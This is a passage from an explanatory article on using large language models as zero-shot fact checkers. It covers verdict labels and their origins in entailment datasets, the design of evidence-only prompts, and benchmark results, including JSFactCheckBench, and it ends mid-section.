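# Large language models as zero-shot fact checkers: evidence-only prompts, the "not enough information" verdict, and how verdicts are scored

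## Claims, evidence and the three verdicts

Automated fact checking uses software to judge whether written sources support a statement. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can do this without special preparation. A user pastes in a statement and a text, asks whether the text supports the statement, and gets an answer within seconds.

Take the sentence "The Louvre closes on Tuesdays". It is a *claim*, a single statement that can be true or false and that somebody wants to check. The *evidence* is the text that the prompt supplies for judging it. The *verdict* is the label the model gives the claim, and one claim can earn any of three verdicts, depending on the evidence:

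| Evidence in the prompt | Verdict |
|---|---|
| "The museum opens every day except Tuesday." | Supported |
| "The museum opens seven days a week." | Refuted |
| "The museum opens at nine and has several entrances." | Not Enough Information |

Not Enough Information (NEI) means that the evidence neither supports nor refutes the claim, which can happen in several situations.

The *checker* is the language model together with the prompt that instructs it to give verdicts, since one model can return different verdicts under different instructions. Researchers measure a checker by running it on a test set of claims whose verdicts people have already decided. A claim's *gold label* is the verdict that the test set's makers count as correct.

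A large language model's *background knowledge* is what it learned in training, as opposed to what the prompt supplies. This probably includes the Louvre's opening days, for example. In a *closed-book* setting, the prompt contains the claim but no evidence, so the model has only its background knowledge to use. In a *zero-shot* setting, the model has not been trained on the task, and the prompt gives instructions but no solved examples. (With three solved examples, the setting would be three-shot.) A zero-shot checker may be given evidence or may work closed-book.

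### Entailment, contradiction and neutral

The three verdicts predate models that can follow a prompt and come from natural language inference, the task of deciding how the meaning of one text bears on another. In *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, Dagan, Glickman and Magnini (2005) turned this task into a public competition. Programs had to determine whether a reader could infer one fragment of text from another, a relation the organisers called entailment. *The Third PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Magnini and colleagues, 2007) defines a text as entailing a hypothesis if a person with a common understanding of language and common background knowledge can infer from the text that the hypothesis is most likely true.

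The first textual entailment competitions accepted only "yes" or "no", and "no" covered both hypotheses that the text contradicted and hypotheses that it neither supported nor contradicted. In 2007 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology added an optional task with a third answer, "unknown", to separate the two, and the main competition adopted it a year later. *The Fifth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, by Bentivogli, Dagan and colleagues, gives examples from the 2009 round. A news report about "the Swedish car manufacturer Volvo" contradicts the hypothesis that Volvo is a car manufacturer from Finland. Another report gives only the number of cases of a childhood disease in Henan and in Shandong, so the correct answer to whether the two Chinese provinces are near each other is "unknown".

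These competitions worked with one or two thousand pairs of texts, too few to train a neural network. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, collected 570,152 pairs. They showed crowd workers the caption of a photo, without the photo, and asked for three new captions: one definitely true of the picture, one that might be true, and one definitely false. For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the instructions suggested "There are animals outdoors" as the true caption, puppies running to catch a stick as the one that might be true, and pets sitting on a couch as the false one. The three categories became the labels entailment, neutral and contradiction, which correspond to Supported, NEI and Refuted.

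Tying both sentences to one photo ensured that they were about the same event, which every Refuted verdict requires. "A boat sank in the Pacific" contradicts "A boat sank in the Atlantic" only if both sentences are about the same boat on the same occasion. If they may be about two boats, the pair is neutral.

For about a tenth of the pairs, four further workers chose a label, and any label with at least three of the five votes became the gold label. In 2% of cases none got that far. The usual measure of agreement here is Fleiss's kappa:

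κ = (P − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

P is the share of annotator pairs who agree, averaged over the items, and Pₑ is the share expected to agree by chance, given how often annotators use each label overall. A score of 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The workers scored 0.70 overall, with 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral, so they agreed least on the label that became NEI.

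### FEVER

The FEVER test set (Fact Extraction and VERification) brought these labels into fact checking. Fifty annotators produced its 185,445 claims in two stages (Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues, 2018).

In the first stage, an annotator received a random sentence from the introduction of a popular Wikipedia page and used it to write claims, each giving one piece of information about the page's subject. The annotator also saw the first sentence of every page that the source sentence linked to. This was a compromise between paraphrases, which would have been too easy to check, and claims drawn freely from the annotator's own knowledge, which would have included some that could not be checked against Wikipedia. For instance, an annotator could combine a sentence about India's land borders with the first sentence of the page on China to write that India borders the world's most populous country.

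The annotators then altered the claims in six ways. They rephrased a claim, negated it, replaced part of it with something similar or dissimilar, or made it more specific or more general. For example, "Barack Obama toured the UK" might become a claim that he had never been there, that he visited France, or that he made a state visit to London. An altered claim could still be true, or Wikipedia might not settle it either way, so the alteration did not determine the label.

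Labelling was a separate stage, and the annotators who did it knew which page a claim came from but not which sentence. They chose among three labels:

- **Supported**: sentences selected from Wikipedia, taken alone, give strong reason to believe that the claim is true.
- **Refuted**: the selected sentences give stronger reason to believe that the claim is false.
- **NotEnoughInfo**: no amount of information in Wikipedia could support or refute the claim, because it is too general or too specific.

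The annotators also recorded the sentences they relied on for the first two labels. NotEnoughInfo claims have no such sentences, so anyone who wants to give one to a checker must first find a text to pair with it.

The guidelines told annotators to use common-sense reasoning but not their knowledge of the world. Thorne and colleagues discuss the claim "Shakira is Canadian", paired with a sentence that calls her a Colombian singer. Annotators were supposed to answer NotEnoughInfo because she could hold both citizenships, though many readers would consider the claim refuted. Where only one answer is possible, as with a place of birth, evidence that gave a different answer did refute the claim. The earlier entailment competitions allowed more assumptions. Giampiccolo and colleagues let annotators assume, for example, that a prime minister is a citizen of the country in question. Gold labels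 from two test sets can therefore differ because the test sets have different conventions for how much a reader may add to the evidence.

Thorne and colleagues measured agreement between annotators by having five people label each of 7,506 claims. Kappa was 0.6841, close to the figure for the photo captions, although FEVER's annotators also had to find the evidence themselves. The team checked 227 examples by hand and judged 91.2% of them correct. Most of the errors were in the choice of evidence sentences, and only four labels were wrong.

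Programs tested on FEVER had to search Wikipedia for evidence as well as judge each claim. The official score gave credit for a Supported or Refuted verdict only if the program had also picked the right sentences. The first system built for FEVER got 50.91% of the labels right, but only 31.87% under this stricter rule. A language model given the evidence in its prompt has less to do because, as in the older inference task, it only has to judge the claim against the text.

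### From trained classifiers to prompts

For several years, the standard tool for that judgement was a classifier, a fairly small neural network trained on thousands of labelled pairs of claims and evidence to assign a probability to each label. *Are Large Language Models Good Fact Checkers* (Cao, Wei and colleagues, 2023) points to two drawbacks. A classifier trained on political claims has to be retrained for financial ones, and labelling the claims it needs takes people a lot of time.

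Cao and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2, which are long out of date, but their study shows how the new method looked at the start. One of their prompts set out the claim and the evidence and asked the model to fill an answer slot with "Supported", "Refuted" or "Irrelevant". "Irrelevant" is a poor label for evidence that relates to a claim without settling it, such as a text on the Louvre's opening hours and entrances that leaves the claim about Tuesdays open. Cao and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 followed no clear principle in deciding whether evidence was sufficient, and the label probably made this worse.

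On English claims with evidence from the web, GPT-3.5 with a plain zero-shot prompt gave the right verdict 56.6% of the time, compared with 65.6% for the DeBERTa classifier. Two fuller prompts, one that defined the task and one that included the words "think step by step", raised GPT-3.5's accuracy to 63.1% and 72.4%. Prompt wording could therefore change GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than the gap between the two models under the plain prompt. When the researchers withheld the evidence and had GPT-3.5 write its own from memory, accuracy was 51.8%. In one case, it presented as real a letter from a satirical article in which Sean Connery refuses to appear in an Apple commercial.

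Prompting has since become the usual way to use these models as checkers, as *Evaluating and Improving Evidence-Grounded Fact-Checking in LLMs via Multi-Round Evidence Ablation* (2026) notes in its survey of earlier work. Researchers who use prompting don't have to set data aside for training. *From Articles to Premises* (2026), for example, reports zero-shot tests on all 13,106 articles in a collection from the American fact-checking site PolitiFact.

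It is less clear whether prompted models also give better verdicts than trained classifiers. *Long Live Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that small trained models beat seven zero-shot models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the task was to classify Reddit comments about false claims, which differs from judging a claim against evidence. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan P, Narenkarthik K and Naren Kumar C, 2026) favoured the prompted model. On 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, the small open model Qwen3 8B scored 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1 that weights the three verdicts equally, while a ready-made inference classifier scored 0.32.

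Most of that gap may come from how the study turned the classifier's output into verdicts. Lakshmi Narayanan P and colleagues discarded the "neutral" probability and rescaled the probabilities of support and contradiction to add up to 1. The verdict was NEI only if neither reached 0.52, which required the two to be nearly equal. NEI was the gold label for half of the test claims.

### Two present uses

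The older use of a checker is to verify claims that circulate in public. Arya, Yenne and Kumar (2026), in *Designing an Automated Fact-Checking Pipeline for Recent Claims*, built a system that searches the web for news about a claim and uses language models to decide whether the reports support it. They hired seven professional fact-checkers to check 174 claims, each less than 24 hours old, and compared their verdicts with the system's. Claims this recent are hard to check because there is little evidence and it is still changing. On claims where the professionals were unanimous, the system scored 0.87 out of 1 for the "support" verdict.

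The other use is checking text written by language models. A chatbot's answer may contain a dozen claims, some right and some wrong. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, a report by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, human reviewers found chatbots presenting outdated information as current, and rules from one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere. Checking by hand is slow, and Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, put the cost at about $7.50 per claim. They split 170 model answers to questions about Japanese social media rumours into 1,913 claims, and three annotators judged each claim against web pages from approved sources. One claim was that calling an ambulance in Japan normally incurs a fee, but according to the evidence the service is free. Of the claims that the evidence settled, 21% were Refuted.

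### Truth and support

Whether a claim is true and whether the given evidence supports it are separate questions, and a checker can get one right and the other wrong. Suppose the Louvre prompt includes a guidebook passage that wrongly lists the museum as open seven days a week. The claim that it closes on Tuesdays is true, but the correct verdict on this evidence is Refuted. Likewise, the correct verdict on a false claim is Supported if the evidence contains the same mistake. In the 2009 example about the two Chinese provinces, the hypothesis that Henan and Shandong are not far apart is true, since they share a border, but its gold label is "unknown" because the news report does not give their locations.

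Thorne and colleagues avoided the labels "true" and "false" because Wikipedia is one source among many. They told the claim writers that some source sentences might be inaccurate and that correcting them was not part of the job. Pages within a source can also contradict each other. One Wikipedia page ranked Pakistan's economy 41st in the world and another ranked it 42nd, so one page would support a claim giving either rank and the other would refute it.

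The wording of a prompt determines which question the model has to answer. The closed-book prompt that Niwa and colleagues used defines Supported as "The statement is correct," which is a judgment about the world. Their prompt with evidence defines it as "The evidence shows the statement to be correct," which is a judgment about a text. Given only the claim, GPT-5.1 scored 0.549 and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.600 on a scale to 1. With the deciding passage added, they scored 0.770 and 0.753. Some of that gain may be unrelated to the models' knowledge, because both settings used the same gold labels. If the approved web pages don't mention a fact, the gold label is NEI, and a closed-book model that correctly remembers the fact loses the point.

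For most claims in a test set, the two questions have the same answer, so it is hard to tell which one a model has answered. Comparing scores with and without evidence can help. *AfrIFact* (2026), a test of fact checking in African languages, reports that adding evidence often made little or no consistent difference, and suggests that the models rely more on what they already know than on the evidence provided. That may be true of the stronger models, but many of the mid-sized open models scored close to chance, and a model that is guessing would show the same lack of improvement.

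## The parts of a fact-checking prompt

A zero-shot checker gets its whole description of the task from the prompt. Niwa and colleagues, who tested six models on claims from chatbot answers, published their templates in full. They made twelve versions of the prompt by combining different parts from a fixed set.

### A template line by line

The prompt opens by giving the model a role, "You are a factchecker system." Most versions then give a reference date, the day the researchers collected the evidence for that claim. The model has to judge the claim as of that day, "not as of your training data". For example, "Alice is the CEO of Company X" may have been true when the model's developers gathered their training data but false by the time somebody checks it. The answers to 46% of the questions behind the claims can change over time, yet adding the date made a significant difference to only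 three of the six models, all small open ones.

One line instructs the model to classify the statement by factuality. The prompt then defines Supported, Refuted and NotEnoughInfo, and lists the three labels again. A prompt without definitions leaves the boundaries between labels unclear, as with "Irrelevant" in the prompt Cao and colleagues gave GPT-3.5.

The instructions come after the labels and require the model to choose exactly one label and print nothing else. They also include the *evidence-only rule*, which is to judge by the supplied evidence and not by background knowledge. In this prompt, the rule reads "Base your judgement on the evidence text", and a second sentence forbids using outside knowledge.

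Some versions also include the question the chatbot was asked and its whole answer, because a sentence taken out of an answer can be hard to understand. "It became the capital in 1869" could be about many cities until one sees that the question was about Japan. But a fluent answer can make every sentence in it look true. The prompt therefore tells the model to use the question and answer only to work out what the claim refers to, and not to "treat agreement with the answer as evidence". This warning had little effect on the small models. LLM-jp-4, for example, labelled 54% of claims Supported without the question and answer and 93% with them. Including them probably had little benefit either, since Niwa and colleagues had already used a model to replace unclear pronouns in the claims.

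The rest of the prompt contains the evidence, the claim and the answer format, in that order. The evidence is a quoted passage, a longer stretch of one web page, or extracts from up to ten pages, each under its web address. The ten-page version has no rule for pages that contradict each other. The answer must be one line with the word "Label" and a verdict, without explanation.

### How the definition of NEI changes

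For closed-book tests, Niwa and colleagues removed the evidence, reworded the three definitions and replaced the evidence-only rule.

| Part of the prompt | Closed-book | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | The statement is correct | The evidence shows it to be correct |
| Refuted | The statement is incorrect | The evidence shows it to be incorrect |
| NotEnoughInfo | It is impossible to determine which; "Choose this when you do not know" | "The evidence is not sufficient to decide" |
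| Basis for the verdict | "your own knowledge" | "the evidence text" |

An NEI verdict indicates a gap in the model's knowledge in a closed-book prompt, but a gap in the supplied text in an evidence-only prompt. Suppose the claim is that the Louvre closes on Tuesdays, and the evidence mentions only its opening hour and entrances. A model that has learned the museum's opening days should answer Supported closed-book and NEI with this evidence. For a similar claim about a village museum that never appeared in the training data, the right answer is NEI closed-book and Supported with a page of opening days that confirms the claim.

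A rise or fall in NEI verdicts between the closed-book prompt and the prompt with evidence is therefore hard to interpret. Many NEI verdicts in a closed-book test may come from gaps in a model's knowledge or from caution about using what it has learned, whereas with evidence the number should depend on the texts. The prompt with evidence also has new definitions, which could also affect the number.

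The closed-book definition of NEI has its own problem because it combines two conditions, that the claim is undecidable and that the model does not know the answer, and a claim can meet one without the other. The guidelines for the human annotators give as an example of NEI the claim that the baseball player Ohtani was born at 21:03 on 5 July 1994. Somebody with access to the birth record could check this, so the claim is decidable, but a model can still choose NEI because it does not know the answer.

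### Twenty-four prompts on four models

*Evaluating open-source Large Language Models for automated fact-checking* (Fontana, Corso and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 prompts on four open models: Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion parameters, Mistral 7B and Mixtral 8x7B. All four are much less capable than the models of late 2026.

Every prompt contained a role, a description of the task, a required output format and a closing reminder of that format. The model had to write an explanation and then give a score from 0 to 100. The researchers wrote prompts in three styles: instructions alone, instructions with solved examples, and solved examples followed by "Let's think step-by-step". For each style, they tried every combination of including or leaving out three extras: fuller definitions of true and false, a second round in which the model reviewed its own answer, and a summary in place of the full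 article. That makes 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 prompts, of which only the eight without solved examples are zero-shot.

The test set held about a thousand claims, each paired with an article about it by a professional fact-checker. In one task, the model decided whether an article and a claim belonged together. In another, it gave a verdict on the claim after reading the article, which stated the fact-checker's verdict. Fontana and colleagues scored the model by F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and combines how often the model is right when it gives a particular verdict with what share of the claims that deserve that verdict receive it.

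On the matching task, Llama 3 70B reached about 0.9 with its better prompts. Mixtral averaged 0.65 and scored below 0.5, the level of guessing, with some prompts. The small Llama did best with the full article and no extras, while Llama 3 70B and Mixtral did best with the fuller definitions. On the verdict task, Llama 3 70B scored about 0.9 on false claims, and on true claims it stayed above 0.6 with every prompt. No prompt was best for every model on either task, so a prompt tuned on one model should be tested again on the next.

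All 24 prompts had a role line, so the study cannot show what that line contributes. It also does not cover the "not enough information" verdict. The researchers counted any score above 50 as True and everything else as False, so an undecided model's answer of 50 counted as False. They sorted the fact-checkers' verdicts the same way, so "unproven" also became False.

### Reasoning before the verdict

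A language model generates each word based on the words before it. If a prompt asks for the verdict first, the explanation that follows cannot affect the verdict and can only justify it. Asking for the reasoning first lets the verdict build on that reasoning, though any mistakes in it can then affect the verdict too.

Tests of GPT-3.5 disagree on whether reasoning first helps. When Cao and colleagues supplied evidence, they got a large gain in accuracy from a prompt with "think step by step". Zhang and Gao (2023), in *Towards LLM-based Fact Verification on News Claims*, found that reasoning first lowered scores in a closed-book test with four solved examples in the prompt. On 200 claims from the fact-checking site Snopes, GPT-3.5 scored 48.5 out of 100 when it answered directly and 44.4 when it reasoned first. On 1,251 claims from PolitiFact, which uses six verdicts, the scores were 27.0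 and 23.7.

One claim Zhang and Gao tested was that Donald Trump had said he loves war, "including with nukes". GPT-3.5 wrote that as president he "gave speeches proclaiming his love for war" and judged the claim true. Professional fact-checkers rated it half-true, because Trump had said that he loved war "in a certain way" and his remark about nuclear weapons concerned whether Japan should have them. Zhang and Gao examined 40 wrong answers and found that 43% contained invented facts and that in 60% the model neglected part of the claim. Missing evidence is a likely reason why the two studies disagree, since a closed-book model has to produce facts that it could otherwise take from a supplied text. The prompts and claims also differed, so this is a guess.

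Very small models may not benefit from a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning unless they are also trained to reason. *ThinknCheck* (Rao, Han and Callison-Burch, 2026) tested a one-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 on whether documents supported claims. It used balanced accuracy, the average of the model's accuracy on supported claims and its accuracy on unsupported claims, on which guessing scores 50. Before further training, the model scored 55.7 with direct answers and 51.4 with step-by-step reasoning. It scored 57.5 after training on examples that contained only the verdict, and 78.1 after training on examples with reasoning before the verdict, slightly above the 77.2 that the paper lists for a zero-shot Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

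With newer models, the prompt no longer fully controls the order of reasoning and verdict, because many of them generate hidden text before the visible answer. In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) required a one-character answer from ten models and switched their reasoning off. Most still produced hidden text, and four produced between 156 and 512 tokens (word pieces) per answer. The words "no explanation" in the October 2026 templates therefore control what a model prints, but the model may still reason first.

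### Splitting the claim

Zhang and Gao designed a prompt called HiSS (Hierarchical Step-by-Step) to stop the model from neglecting parts of a claim. Its solved examples lead the model through three stages:

1. The model splits the claim into smaller ones. The claim about Trump becomes one about a love of war and one about a love of nuclear war.
2. For each smaller claim, the model writes questions one at a time and states whether it is confident of the answer. If it is not, a program sends the question to Google and pastes the top result into the prompt.
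3. The model gives a verdict on the original claim.

HiSS scored 53.9 on the Snopes claims and 37.5 on the PolitiFact claims, well above direct answers. Most of the improvement seems to have come from giving the model evidence. On the Snopes claims, removing the searches lowered the score to 49.8, close to the 48.5 for direct answers. Removing the splitting step instead lowered the score by only 1.5 points, which on 200 claims is about three verdicts.

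Splitting claims helped less in later tests on stronger checkers. *MiniCheck* (2024), which introduced a small trained checker of that name, also reports a test in which GPT-4 judged each part of a claim separately. A claim counted as supported only if every part was supported. GPT-4's results hardly changed, while the cost rose two- to fourfold.

In *Decomposition Dilemmas*, Hu, Long and Wang (2024) investigated why splitting claims into parts had helped in some studies and hurt in others. On claims from Wikipedia, the balanced accuracy of AlignScore, a weak checker, rose from 54.8 to 56.9 with the best of three splitting methods, while that of MiniCheck fell from 80.0 to between 71.1 and 76.8. In the cases that splitting had made worse, the researchers found parts that left out a cause or a comparison, used "they" without saying who it meant, were unnecessary, or changed the claim's meaning.

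They describe the trade-off with a simple model. Let A(k) be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity k, and let e be the chance that the search for evidence misleads it. Accuracy on the whole claim is then

A(k_whole) × (1 − e)

After splitting, the parts are simpler, but there is a chance D that the splitting itself goes wrong. Each part also needs its own search, so the chance of being misled grows to some larger number E:

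A(k_part) × (1 − D) × (1 − E)

Suppose e and D are 0.1 and E is 0.2. When claims are divided, a weak checker that is right on 60% of whole claims and 80% of parts goes from 0.54 to 0.58, while a strong one that is right on 85% and 90% drops from 0.77 to 0.65. These figures are invented. Hu and colleagues did not measure the error rates, but they did vary the text length and the number of parts. For single sentences, F1 fell from 0.94 undivided to 0.85 in nine parts. For nine-sentence texts, it rose from 0.62 undivided to 0.73 in six parts, then fell back to 0.62 in nine.

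Searching separately for each part is one source of error in this model, but giving the checker good evidence for every part may not improve its verdicts. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with zero-shot prompts for Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model. People split 399 Twitter rumours into parts with a model's help, marked the evidence for each part and gave each part a verdict. When Qwen3-14B judged the undivided rumours, its macro-F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each verdict) was 0.564. Adding the parts to the prompt, with their evidence and the human verdicts, raised the score to 0.627. Without the human verdicts, the score was 0.549, lower than for the undivided rumours.

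The gain therefore depended on correct verdicts that a real checker would first have to work out. Another collection, MMM-Fact, has no human verdicts on the parts of a claim and no separate evidence for each part. When Akhter and colleagues listed the parts and repeated all the evidence after each one, the score fell from 0.755 to 0.688. There is little reason to ask a model to split a short claim that has a single passage of evidence.

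### Questions and answers before the verdict

The prompt can also structure the reasoning by having the model write questions about the claim and answer them from the evidence. *Zero-Shot Learning and Key Points Are All You Need for Automated Fact-Checking* (Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani, Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani and Beigy, 2024) does this with Llama 3 70B and two zero-shot prompts. The first has the model extract two to four key points from the claim, which a program uses to search a collection of web texts. The second contains the claim and the texts the program found. The model must write one to four questions with answers, citing one text for each answer, then a short justification, and then the verdict.

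The second prompt describes the steps in much more detail than the October 2026 templates do, but the verdicts in much less. It names four labels, including one for conflicting evidence, but defines none of them. It has no evidence-only rule. It also describes unanswerable questions as "very rare", which may make the model less likely to conclude that the evidence is insufficient.

The system came tenth of 23 in a public competition, with a score of 0.27 against 0.11 for the organisers' baseline. A correct verdict earned credit only if its questions and answers were close enough to those human annotators had written. The two systems searched for evidence in different ways, and Ghiasvand Mohammadkhani and colleagues did not run their prompt without the questions, so nobody can tell how much the questions improved the verdicts. The questions and answers do make the verdict easier to check,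 because a reader can compare each answer with the text it cites.

### Label order and output format

The October 2026 templates list Supported first in all three places where the labels appear, so a model biased towards the first option would choose Supported more often.

The preference for the option listed first seems to be small in most recent models and large in a few. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), which tests whether models change their verdicts under pressure from a user, reports that putting an option first raised its share of answers by 2.1 percentage points on average. In 82.7% of cases, a model gave the same answer in all 33 repetitions, 12 of which had the order reversed. For GPT-5 mini, however, order effects reached 23.3 points on yes-or-no questions.

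Wang and colleagues found larger effects in a different task, rating the sentiment of film reviews on a scale from 1 to 5 with 25 solved examples in the prompt. They reversed the scale so that 1 meant "very positive" instead of "very negative". The share of ratings that changed ranged from 8.5% for GPT-5.4 to 19.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Llama 4 Maverick. Models usually choose their words with some randomness, so some ratings can change even when the same prompt is run twice. With that randomness switched on, reversing the scale had a clearly larger effect than rerunning the same prompt in six of the ten models.

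Neither test used claims with evidence. The effect may be smaller on verdicts than on film reviews, because a checker has only three verdicts, and Wang and colleagues also found that scales with fewer steps gave more stable answers. Anyone building a checker can measure the effect by running a sample of claims with the labels in two orders and counting the verdicts that change.

The output format matters because a program usually has to read the verdict. Fontana and colleagues first asked for a label, but the models often answered inconsistently, so they switched to scores in a fixed data format. Even then, many answers contained no usable score. In the verdict task, under each model's median prompt, 6.6% of answers from Llama 3 70B were unusable, compared with 37% from Mixtral, 39% from the small Llama and all of those from Mistral 7B. The 256-token limit on answers may have contributed,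 since a long explanation could use up the space before the model reached the score.

Failures like these can distort a comparison between prompts. If 39% of a checker's answers are unusable and 90% of the rest are correct, it has given the right verdict on only 55% of the claims, but a score that leaves out the unusable answers would still be 90%.

A score from 0 to 100 lets users decide later how much support a claim needs, but it is less suited to three verdicts. A middle range could stand for NEI. However, a model might also answer 50 when the evidence is plentiful and contradictory, and users could not tell the two cases apart from the number alone.

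## Restricting the model to supplied evidence

The evidence-only rule limits a checker to a supplied text, which a person or a search program must choose first. The text may be a single sentence or extracts from ten web pages, and the model has more to do when the text is longer.

### Passages, pages and search results

Suppose the claim is again that the Louvre closes on Tuesdays. If the prompt supplies only "The museum opens every day except Tuesday", the model just has to judge whether that sentence supports the claim. The sentence is the *deciding passage*, the part of a source that settles the matter. If the prompt supplies the museum's whole visitor page, the model also has to find that passage among the ticket prices and directions. If the prompt supplies ten search results, they may include pages about other museums or an old timetable, so the model also has to choose a page to rely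 on.

A checker that scores badly when given search results could be weak at finding evidence, selecting it, or judging claims against it. Testing the same claims with each form of evidence helps to separate these abilities. Niwa and colleagues designed JSFactCheckBench, a set of 1,913 Japanese claims, for this kind of test.

### How JSFactCheckBench works

The claims come from answers to 85 questions about social media rumours. Two models, chosen at random from eleven, answered each question, and a small Llama model split the answers into claims. For each claim, a program searched the web and kept up to ten pages from a fixed list of 1,397 domains, which includes government offices, universities, newspapers and listed companies. Niwa and colleagues left two fact-checking sites off the list because an article there might state the verdict on the claim being tested.

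The three annotators copied out the deciding passage when they judged a claim Supported or Refuted. If one annotator chose Supported or Refuted and another chose NEI, the gold label was the first annotator's verdict, because it came with a passage. Two more annotators later judged 50 of the claims from the recorded passages, and all the labels agreed for 94% of them.

Of the 1,913 claims, 175 were opinions or other unverifiable statements. The remaining 1,738 count towards the scores: 929 Supported, 250 Refuted and 559 NEI.

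Each of the twelve settings combines one of the templates' three amounts of context with one of four kinds of evidence. The context is the claim alone, the claim with the date, or the claim with the date, question and answer. The model gets no evidence, the deciding passage, up to 6,000 characters of the page centred on that passage, or up to ten pages, each cut to 600 characters. If a claim has a deciding passage, the ten-page evidence always includes it, so a model never fails there just because the search missed it.

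Niwa and colleagues tested four open Japanese models with 8 to 12 billion parameters and two commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 5. These are the macro-F1 scores with the claim alone:

| Model | No evidence | Deciding passage | One page | Up to ten pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Swallow | 0.444 | 0.691 | 0.569 | 0.458 |
| Qwen3-Swallow | 0.463 | 0.695 | 0.670 | 0.622 |
| LLM-jp-4 | 0.485 | 0.752 | 0.670 | 0.624 |
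| Mistral-Nemo-Ja | 0.490 | 0.724 | 0.629 | 0.581 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.549 | 0.770 | 0.701 | 0.700 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.600 | 0.753 | 0.718 | 0.705 |

Without evidence, all six models scored above the 0.313 expected from random verdicts, so they could judge some claims from background knowledge. Supplying the passage that decides the claim raised every score by at least 0.15 and brought the models' scores within 0.08 of each other. When given a whole page, every model scored 0.025 to 0.122 lower than with the passage.

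When the prompt held extracts from ten pages instead of one page, the open models' scores fell by another 0.046 to 0.111, while those of the commercial models, GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5, barely changed. The ten 600-character extracts were together as long as the single 6,000-character page, so the open models probably had trouble choosing among the pages rather than handling the length. Llama-3.1-Swallow did barely better than it had closed-book, even though the deciding passage was in the prompt. A developer who tests a small model only on deciding passages will therefore overestimate how well it works on search results.

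According to Niwa's description of the dataset, *JSFactCheckBench Dataset Terms of Use*, NEI claims have no recorded passage. The paper does not explain what the evidence block contained for these claims in the passage and single-page settings. If it was empty, a model could recognise an NEI claim from the missing text alone, inflating the scores in both settings, since almost a third of the scored claims are NEI. The effect may be small, because GPT-5.1 and Sonnet 5 scored about as well with ten pages, where nearly every NEI claim has some text.

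### The question, the answer and the date

When Niwa and colleagues added the chatbot's question and answer to the prompt, the four open models lost the benefit of the evidence. Their scores fell from between 0.666 and 0.745, with the deciding passage and the date, to between 0.334 and 0.370. LLM-jp-4 labelled 93% of claims Supported, and a program that gave every claim that label would score 0.23. GPT-5.1 fell only from 0.776 to 0.714, and Sonnet 5 from 0.761 to 0.750.

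In the closed-book setting, the open models had no evidence to check the chatbot's answer against, and three of the four scored below random verdicts. With small models, it is therefore safer to rewrite the claim so that it stands alone than to supply the answer it came from.

Stating the reference date had smaller effects, of at most 0.063 in either direction. With ten pages, the date raised Llama-3.1-Swallow's score from 0.458 to 0.521, but with the deciding passage it lowered Qwen3-Swallow's from 0.695 to 0.666. Niwa and colleagues suggest that the three models affected may have learned some facts together with their dates.

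### Claims that answer the question

Some claims in an answer matter more than others. If someone asks whether calling an ambulance in Japan is free, the claim that it is free answers the question, while the claim that the hospital may charge for treatment adds related information. Of the scored claims, 460 answer the question directly and 1,142 add related information.

All six models were less accurate on the direct answers than on the additions, by 3.6 to 12.4 percentage points when they had the whole page. The difference was statistically significant for three of them. Sonnet 5 had the highest accuracy over all claims, 74.6%, but it got 67.0% of the direct answers right, compared with 70.7% for GPT-5.1. There are far more additions than direct answers, so the weaker results on direct answers have little effect on overall accuracy.

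The two groups have nearly the same mix of gold labels, so the labels do not explain the gap. The gap may exist because the questions came from rumours. A direct answer concerns the disputed point, and sources may be less clear about that than about background facts.

### Evidence inside a longer text

The evidence in JSFactCheckBench is fairly short. In *Context Shapes LLMs Retrieval-Augmented Fact-Checking Effectiveness*, Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues (2026) tested much longer prompts on five open models: Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen2.5 (7 billion) and Qwen3 (8 and 32 billion). Their *forced choice* prompt allowed only Supported or Refuted, so a model that found no useful evidence still had to pick one.

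The claims came from three test sets. HOVER has claims that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, FEVEROUS has claims about Wikipedia's text and tables, and ClimateFEVER has real-world claims about the climate. Bernardelle and colleagues first measured accuracy with no evidence, and then with the evidence that the makers of each test set had marked and no other text:

| Test set | Claims | Claim only | With evidence | Gain, by model |
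|---|---|---|---|---|
| HOVER | 4,000 | 0.53–0.64 | 0.61–0.65 | 0.01–0.10 |
| FEVEROUS | 4,000 | 0.61–0.64 | 0.76–0.82 | 0.14–0.20 |
| ClimateFEVER | 907 | 0.72–0.83 | 0.79–0.85 | 0.01–0.08 |

The high closed-book scores on ClimateFEVER may not reflect extensive knowledge of the climate. The figures in the paper imply that about 72% of these claims share one gold label, so always giving that verdict would score about 0.72, the same as the small Llama. On HOVER, accuracy stayed at or below 0.65 even with the right evidence. The models may have had trouble combining facts from different articles, though Bernardelle and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

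They then padded the prompts with text from Wikipedia's article on llamas, to lengths of 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 tokens. At each length, they placed the evidence at eleven points from the beginning to the end, which gave 44 combinations for each model.

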